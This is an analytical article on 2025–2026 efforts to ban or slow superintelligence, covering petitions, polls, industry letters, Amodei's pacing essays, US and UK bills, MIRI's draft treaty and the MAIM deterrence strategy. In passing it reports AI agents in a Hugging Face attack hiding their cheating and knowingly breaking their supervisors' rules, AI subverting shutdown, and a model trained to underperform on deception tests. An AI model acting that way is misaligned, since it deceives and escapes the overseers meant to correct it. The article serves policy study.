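A short preamble explains the call for a halt. It says that innovative AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, but that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. It lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The preamble relies on the companies' own declarations, and this would have been harder before OpenAI, Meta and others announced the goal by name.

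The list of first signatories was politically much broader than those of 2023. It put Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck beside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch announcement in a copy dated the following March, also names:

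- the AI researchers Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton;
- Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland;
- the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI;
- Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, the actor Stephen Fry, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 signatures on launch day, and by that evening the institute claimed over 15,000. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety put the total above 50,000, and *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the organisers at the Future of Life Institute, put it at almost 65,000 in its text. An undated counter on the statement's page shows 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The total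 may since have reached 134,015, the figure next to the statement in the institute's undated list of open letters, but that figure could belong to the neighbouring letter.

The institute checks signatures by email and filters out duplicates, so the signature totals are probably roughly right. They measure how far a campaign spread among people who already agreed with it, but not what share of the public agrees.

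Most of the people who would have to stop did not sign the statement, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Suleyman. Musk did not sign either, although he had signed the pause letter. By the end of October, the signatories included some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress.

### Why the signatories could agree on superintelligence

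A ban on superintelligence would let people keep using today's AI, whereas a ban on "AI more powerful than GPT-4" would by now cover ordinary products. The organisers emphasised this. In the announcement, Hardin asks for "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education instead of a general slowdown. Moore wanted such tools developed "rapidly", and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted them for curing diseases and strengthening national security.

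The word "superintelligence" also let people sign the statement even if they disagreed about present systems and had different priorities. Gordon-Levitt complained that technology companies' products "groom our kids" and turn people into "slop junkies". In the same document, Bengio worried mainly about systems that might surpass most people within a few years.

The signatories didn't have to agree on whether anybody should ever build superintelligence. Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", whereas Fry called it "a frontier too far" and Moore thought creating it was immoral. The two conditions in the text suit both groups, because someone who expects scientists never to reach a consensus can read the prohibition as permanent. The signatories also disagreed about the word "ban". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that experts wanted to ban superintelligence,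 while Russell insisted that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Many of these signatories would not have signed a petition against "transformative AI", because they want the medical advances that the term includes. But because the statement is limited to "superintelligence", it does not address people's worries about systems already on sale.

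### What opinion polls found

The institute published a poll of about 2,000 US adults alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". The Center for AI Safety described respondents as opposing superintelligence "at least until" developers prove it safe, which suggests that the 64% includes people who never want it.

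Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5% from 100%, which counts everyone who was undecided or wanted something in between as an opponent of the race.

Pollsters without a petition to promote asked related questions a year later, after the Hugging Face break-in and a summer of warnings from inside the industry. Their results also show widespread worry, but less support for stopping:

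- CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked about pace, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful systems until somebody could assess their safety, 47% wanted to slow it for the same purpose, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives that breakdown.
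- In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The share of Americans content with the present course is therefore 5%, 14% or 27%, depending on the poll. Samples and dates differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. To count as content, the institute's respondents had to endorse "unregulated" development, Quinnipiac's had to endorse the current pace, and AP-NORC's only had to find the speed about right. The difference in dates makes the gap more striking, since one would expect less contentment after the events of 2026 than in 2025.

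Polls on competition with China show the same effect. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China on AI, while slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents called this extremely or very important. The difference is probably due to the many people who think it is only somewhat important.

The number of answers a pollster offers also affects the result. Quinnipiac's four options let people ask for slower development without asking for a halt. If the 47% who chose slower development had to choose only between carrying on and waiting until AI is safe, many would presumably choose to wait, so support for waiting could be anywhere from 30% to 77% without anyone changing their mind. The condition in the institute's question has a similar effect, because few people will say that a company should build something dangerous before it is safe.

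Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described the Sanders and Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported majority support in every group, including 63% of Republicans. But the question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters could not support one without the other. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a clearer survey result, with over half of US voters opposing companies building superintelligent AI.

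The polls consistently show that most Americans want more caution than they are getting. They are much weaker evidence that most would support a prohibition if someone explained its drawbacks. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, observed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The October 2025 statement is mostly about the threat from AI itself.

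### Company employees ask for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of that work.

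The letter asks for a way to slow automated AI research but doesn't ask anyone to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The letter also doesn't mention superintelligence. It focuses on automated AI research, which companies can observe internally and which might eventually produce superintelligence.

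*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Far fewer people signed this letter than the superintelligence statement, but their names carry more weight on this subject because they build the systems. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

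Most of their colleagues didn't sign, at least at first. An early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was missing from the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and calls the letter the most important open letter in years. He thinks its modest request and mild description of the risks made so many senior signatures possible.

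Nate Soares thought the same mildness misled readers. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge whose engineers disagreed that much would be closed at once. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's break-ins to one reader and the end of humanity to another. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it.

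On the day his chief scientist signed the appeal, Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September 2026, goes further than the July letter because he wanted the slowdown to begin. He had come to this view because AI had been speeding up AI development since about that summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a misaligned swarm of agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

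Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities.

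Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, repeated that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law for frontier companies that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. It would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and he suggested no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

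The most concrete part of Amodei's plan is a waiting period, which he wants the law to set at 60 to 90 days, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

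Olle Häggström found the 14 days almost indescribably inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the new essay, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Häggström's criticism holds up better against Anthropic's own rule than against the proposed law. He assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Under Anthropic's rule, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Under the law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei hoped for. Both totals are upper limits, because the previous model can continue the research while the new one is held back.

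Amodei has refused to consider a pause. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If it would, Amodei's objection is about China and might have a diplomatic solution. If it wouldn't, he is relying on his belief that Anthropic can build the technology safely, and Mowshowitz found no explanation for that belief. Representative Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported.

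### Does anyone know what the ban would cover?

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on superintelligence, which its organisers describe in two ways. The preamble refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin's announcement refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" of them. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used a third description, "vastly more capable than humans". A system that outperformed everyone at 60% of tasks but did very badly at the rest would meet the announcement's definition but not the preamble's. Such a system is plausible, given how uneven the abilities of 2026's models are.

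Dean Ball and others objected that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out and that the statement gave no detail on how to do it. Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details later. The Center for AI Safety reported both views in October 2025. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which calls for a mechanism for slowing AI down but, like the earlier statement, does not provide one. He argued that failing to plan how to slow AI down would be negligent.

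Alexander's reply works for a petition, which is meant to show that many people oppose something, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether next month's training run would be illegal. Legislators who borrow the statement's wording therefore have to supply the definition themselves.

### Who decides when the conditions are met?

The statement doesn't set a threshold for "broad scientific consensus" or specify which scientists count. If 90% of AI researchers must agree, a small minority could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, whereas a 60% threshold could allow development to start while two in five experts still warn against it. "Strong public buy-in" is even less precise, because the choice of poll question can shift the result by tens of percentage points, and the statement doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree.

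Although the test is vague, there is plainly no consensus that anyone can build superintelligence safely when AI researchers commonly give extinction a chance of 5% or more. The vagueness would matter only if opinion moved a long way. Russell's reading also helps with the vagueness, since regulators already decide whether the evidence for a new drug is good enough without waiting for every scientist to agree. But they can do this because a law specifies the regulator and the kind of evidence required, and the statement specifies neither.

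### The power to enforce a ban

Enforcing a prohibition requires the power to stop people who ignore it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks this power is itself the danger. Attacking Amodei's second essay, he argued that it dealt at length with making AI trustworthy but never asked how to keep regulators trustworthy once they could shut AI down. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also expected that only large laboratories could afford to comply with the rules, which would keep new competitors out.

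The criticism applies more strongly to a full prohibition than to Amodei's waiting periods. A lasting worldwide ban would need inspectors in every country with enough chips. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in their book, which proposes an eight-chip limit. The Statement on Superintelligence does not mention inspectors, so someone could sign it without noticing that a ban would need them.

Amodei answers partly that society already gives regulators such powers over aircraft and medicines. He would also confine the rules to frontier companies and leave US states free to go further. These limits reduce the number of people a regulator could harm, but they don't settle who would overrule it if it favoured one company or served a president's interests. Daniel Faggella, commenting on the July letter, saw two terrible extremes, international tyranny and uncontrollable AI, and considered preparation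 for pacing a way to stay near the middle. Whether that middle exists depends on how intrusive verification has to be, which is one of the things the July signatories wanted governments to find out.

### Rivals who carry on

The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither pressed ahead.

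In the autumn, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's first essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

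Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) suggests how they can reduce that risk, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination need government support.

The usual reply is that an American lead allows some delay. Amodei puts American laboratories at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and wants to protect that lead with export controls on chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* stresses his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. But even a full year's lead allows only a one-year delay, and the Statement on Superintelligence has no time limit. Its supporters therefore need China to stop as well, which a 90-day waiting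 period might not require.

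## Superintelligence in bills, draft treaties and security strategy

Unlike a petition for a ban, a criminal law against building superintelligence has to define the term clearly enough for developers to know what they mustn't build. Members of Congress have defined the term in two bills since September 2025, and a British MP has introduced a third bill with a very different definition. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

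Both American bills also contain a threshold for computing power. Officials can count the calculations used to train a system much more easily than they can judge how clever it is.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who refused could not release their systems and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

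The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with unprecedented risks to humanity.

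The three conditions together are less strict than they look. The first excludes little. Developers routinely turn models that only answer questions into agents, so such a model might still count as easy to modify to act autonomously. The second requires only that a system match humans, which most people would call AGI. The third combines "potentially" with "could plausibly", so it would be hard to prove that a capable system didn't meet it.

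The vague definition would do limited harm, because no penalty depends on it. The Energy Department would use it to advise Congress on whether systems might reach superintelligence, and to prepare options for preventing or managing that, including "potential nationalization". The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

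The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" much more broadly than the term is usually understood, covering any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. A chatbot that replies in English when a user asks for French would seem to qualify, even though people could easily switch it off.

The bill doesn't appear to have advanced far. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action, while The Lobby News' *S. 2938* lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee, and neither records a vote. The testing idea has spread a little, as a legislative framework from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican, includes an Energy Department programme with the same name.

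### A data centre moratorium that quotes the petition

Sanders's first bill to mention superintelligence was the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The word appears only in the findings, the opening list of facts that Congress would endorse by passing the bill. There he quotes the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the 2023 call by OpenAI's founders for coordination on superintelligence, which he attributes to Altman alone. The bill doesn't define the term, and nothing in it depends on a definition.

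Most of the case for the moratorium concerns AI's impact. Six of the ten warnings in the first finding are at least partly about AI or robots replacing workers. Another is Demis Hassabis's statement that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and ten times faster. Karnofsky also defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial revolution.

The moratorium would stop construction and upgrades at data centres that develop or run AI models at scale, and at others above 20 megawatts that have dense racks or liquid cooling. It would last until Congress passed laws to:

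- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent job displacement and share AI's gains with the public;
- protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage.

The bill would also ban US exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. But existing data centres could keep running, so a company that already had 100,000 chips could keep training models on them. The bill would limit how fast computing capacity grows but not stop anyone from trying to build superintelligence.

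Six months later, Sanders proposed to ban a type of system outright, so he had to define it. He still made arguments about impact, but they suited a bill about electricity and jobs better than one that could send people to prison for what they build.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises, and quotes earlier ones by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced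 faster than their safeguards.

The bill's main prohibitions are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released.

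That threshold is low by 2026 standards. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days and the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, which is ten times higher, in about a month. The pause would therefore cover practically any new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but it imposes extra duties on developers above that level rather than stopping their work.

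Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives whoever controls the department's budget and appointments a lot of power over how long the pause lasts. Senators who disliked the AI industry could prolong it by refusing to confirm officials, and a president who wanted to end it could hire quickly and issue weak rules. Unless the bill makes an exception, the ban on modification may also prevent companies from removing dangerous flaws by retraining models already on sale.

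Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

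Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

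Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, substantial risk. That standard would help a developer who reasonably but wrongly expected a model to fall short of superintelligence. It wouldn't fix a vague definition, though, because prosecutors would still have to prove that the model was a superintelligence. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is illegal.

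### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Sanders and Casar have published two definitions of superintelligence. Each has one part about intelligence and another about the ability to disempower humanity, and a system qualifies if it meets either part.

The one-page summary defines superintelligence to include AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines it more narrowly, as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Stan's account of the bill's text also describes a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks.

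The sponsors were inconsistent from the start. Their 3 September announcement described systems that "surpass" human intelligence and also extended the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

Neither version specifies which humans to compare against, so "human cognitive performance" could mean any level from the median adult to the best expert. The preamble to the October 2025 statement, by contrast, refers to all humans.

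Two examples show how much the wording matters: a frontier model of late 2026 such as GPT-6 Astra, which is far better than most people at mathematics and programming but still uneven, and an imaginary system that does every cognitive task exactly as well as a competent adult, at normal human speed.

| Definition | Frontier model of late 2026 | Imaginary human-level system |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal (all three conditions) | Undecided; "most domains" and "long stretches" are unclear | Undecided; depends on whether it could change itself to escape control |
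| Sanders–Casar, first version, intelligence | Probably yes | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar, later version, intelligence | Undecided; depends on the list of domains and the humans in the comparison | No at human speed; undecided if it runs much faster |
| Sanders–Casar, both versions, disempowerment | Probably not, but hard to test | Probably not as one copy; undecided for a million |

The frontier model is a difficult case because there is no agreed list of domains. Suppose officials test it in 20 academic and technical subjects and it beats people in 12 of them, or 60%. They then add 20 kinds of everyday work, such as managing an office or calming an angry customer, and it beats people in three. It is now ahead in 15 of 40 domains, or 37.5%, so the same model no longer exceeds people in most domains.

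The first version would avoid much of this difficulty, because a "broad range" can be less than half. But it would probably ban products that millions of people already use. Under that definition, a prosecutor could quote in court Brockman's view that AI has already reached AGI.

The human-level system is easy to classify under the later version as long as it works at human speed. If its owner runs it 50 times faster, it does in a week what takes a person nearly a year. It then exceeds human "performance" only if performance includes speed. Bostrom would count it as a speed superintelligence if the difference were large enough, but a company's lawyers could argue that it makes no better decisions than before.

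The first version of the bill, with the wording "match or exceed", would have permanently banned human-level AI. The later version says "exceeds", so after the pause a company could apply for a charter to build human-level AI, and only systems beyond that level would stay banned. The new wording is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence and makes the bill easier to defend to people who want AI to do science but not to rule.

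### Defining a system by the harm it could do

The second part of the Sanders–Casar definition, as first summarized, covers any system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The later version adds systems able to destroy humanity. The first summary gave "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example, but the September press release mentions only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" is sensible, because a good propaganda tool might undermine a government without threatening humanity.

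Disempowerment is an effect on the world, so this part of the definition adds impact back to a definition based on capability. The effect need only be possible, so officials can act before it happens. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly defined their levels of transformative AI by potential impact. The wording also covers an aligned superintelligence that could take over but would not try to, which matters to people who expect even an aligned system to end human control.

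But a system's ability to disempower people depends partly on their defences. A model that could take control of any power station connected to the internet would be far more dangerous in a country that has connected all its power stations than in one that runs them offline. If the first country disconnected its power stations, the model might no longer legally count as a superintelligence, even though nobody had changed the model.

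Testing is even harder. Officials can directly test whether a model solves equations, but it would be too dangerous to test whether it could defeat humanity that way. They would have to infer that from simulations and tests of smaller abilities, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue may fail when they matter most.

Casar's bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI that replaces people in developing new AI. Officials could test for each of these without waiting for a catastrophe.

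These precursors might well matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another they were breaking their supervisors' rules. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, some existing systems already have a precursor. How much this would restrict developers depends on how severe the deception must be, since almost any language model can write a lie on request.

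Companies can evade a law that defines what it covers by a list of features, as the federal assault weapons ban of 1994 showed. Congress banned some guns by name and others by combinations of features such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks, and manufacturers then sold similar guns without those features. An AI company could likewise train a model to do badly on a test of deception without reducing its ability to deceive.

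### Support and prospects for the ban

Several people who work at AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might go very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", a little weaker than the bill's permanent ban.

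Some AI safety campaigners, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, didn't endorse the ban. Steinhauser credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause wouldn't depend on one.

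Sanders answers the objection about China by citing Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite being an "arch-conservative". The example shows that rivals can make a deal, but it is weaker support for pausing first, because neither leader stopped building weapons while waiting for the other to agree.

The bill was unlikely to pass from the start because Republicans controlled Congress. It also conflicted with President Trump's policy. Licensing is central to the bill, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

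The November midterm elections somewhat improved the bill's chances. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, then asked her party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". On 2 December Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded the pause and the ban (Phillips, *Call Me A Radical*, 2026).

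Sanders also told the Senate that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to policies against the advance of AI. The best evidence for this comes from local votes on data centres. Landes reports that voters faced about 45 ballot measures and passed about 33 that restricted the centres. But those campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are much better evidence of the appeal of Sanders's March bill than of his September one.

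Both versions of the ban were still in committee when Landes and Tom's Guide wrote about them. If they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A ban would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. It is therefore very unlikely to become law while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind.

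### Britain's bill

In 2026, shortly before Sanders's bill reached the Senate, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. It had also supported peers in the House of Lords debate that January.

Sobel's bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The quoted wording corresponds only to the disempowerment part of the Sanders–Casar definition and makes no comparison with human intelligence. It also sets a lower bar, because a threat to one country is enough.

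This definition avoids arguments about which humans to compare a system with and how many domains to include, but a system could meet it without being superintelligent in any ordinary sense. For example, a narrow hacking program that could shut down every police control room might qualify even if it couldn't write a sentence. It is again unclear whether the late-2026 frontier model qualifies, because that depends more on its hacking ability and the government's ability to resist it than on its general intelligence. A single human-level system probably wouldn't qualify, though many copies with access to government networks might.

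In his speech, Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The bill's definition, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, includes none of those abilities, but the bill would also monitor and limit precursors to superintelligence. It would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

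Pinsent Masons considers the bill unlikely to become law, because private members' bills very rarely do without government support and parliamentary time. ControlAI may have wanted the bill mainly as a model, since the group says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

All the bills leave the international problem mostly to future diplomacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes draft text in an appendix. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate protections were in place. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban it permanently, although a later Congress could repeal the ban.

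MIRI bases its proposal on the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but also discusses how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. This widens the proposal's audience, since many researchers who reject near-certain doom would accept a figure near 10%. They might not accept the same treaty, however, because the benefits people would lose during decades of delay weigh more heavily against a 10% risk than a 95% one.

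The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. Taken literally, this is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all", so a system worse than humans at a single task wouldn't count. But the treaty doesn't depend on recognising a superintelligence, because its limits would apply much earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations in a training run and ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

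The countries involved don't trust one another, so verification is central to the plan. Inspectors would keep track of AI chips and check what their owners use them for. This is more practical than inspecting software, which anyone can copy and whose abilities may be hard to judge by examining it. Limits on chips and limits on training support each other. At the chip speed estimated earlier, someone with eight H100s, the most that Yudkowsky and Soares would let people own without monitoring, would need about a century to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins.

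Better algorithms would weaken both limits over time, so the treaty also restricts research. The research restrictions are the hardest part to enforce, because a new algorithm can fit in a short document and needs no factory.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that rival states won't trust each other enough to agree to stop developing superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta a few months later. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and treat it mainly as a threat to the balance of power between states.

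The central idea of "Superintelligence Strategy" is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If the United States began a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence, China would fear American domination if the project succeeded and a disaster for everyone if the Americans lost control of the system. China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. The United States would expect this and has the same options against a Chinese project, so neither country would make the attempt.

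Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this situation. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing which attacks would follow which provocations, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect one another's projects. Besides deterrence, they propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and manufacturing more chips at home.

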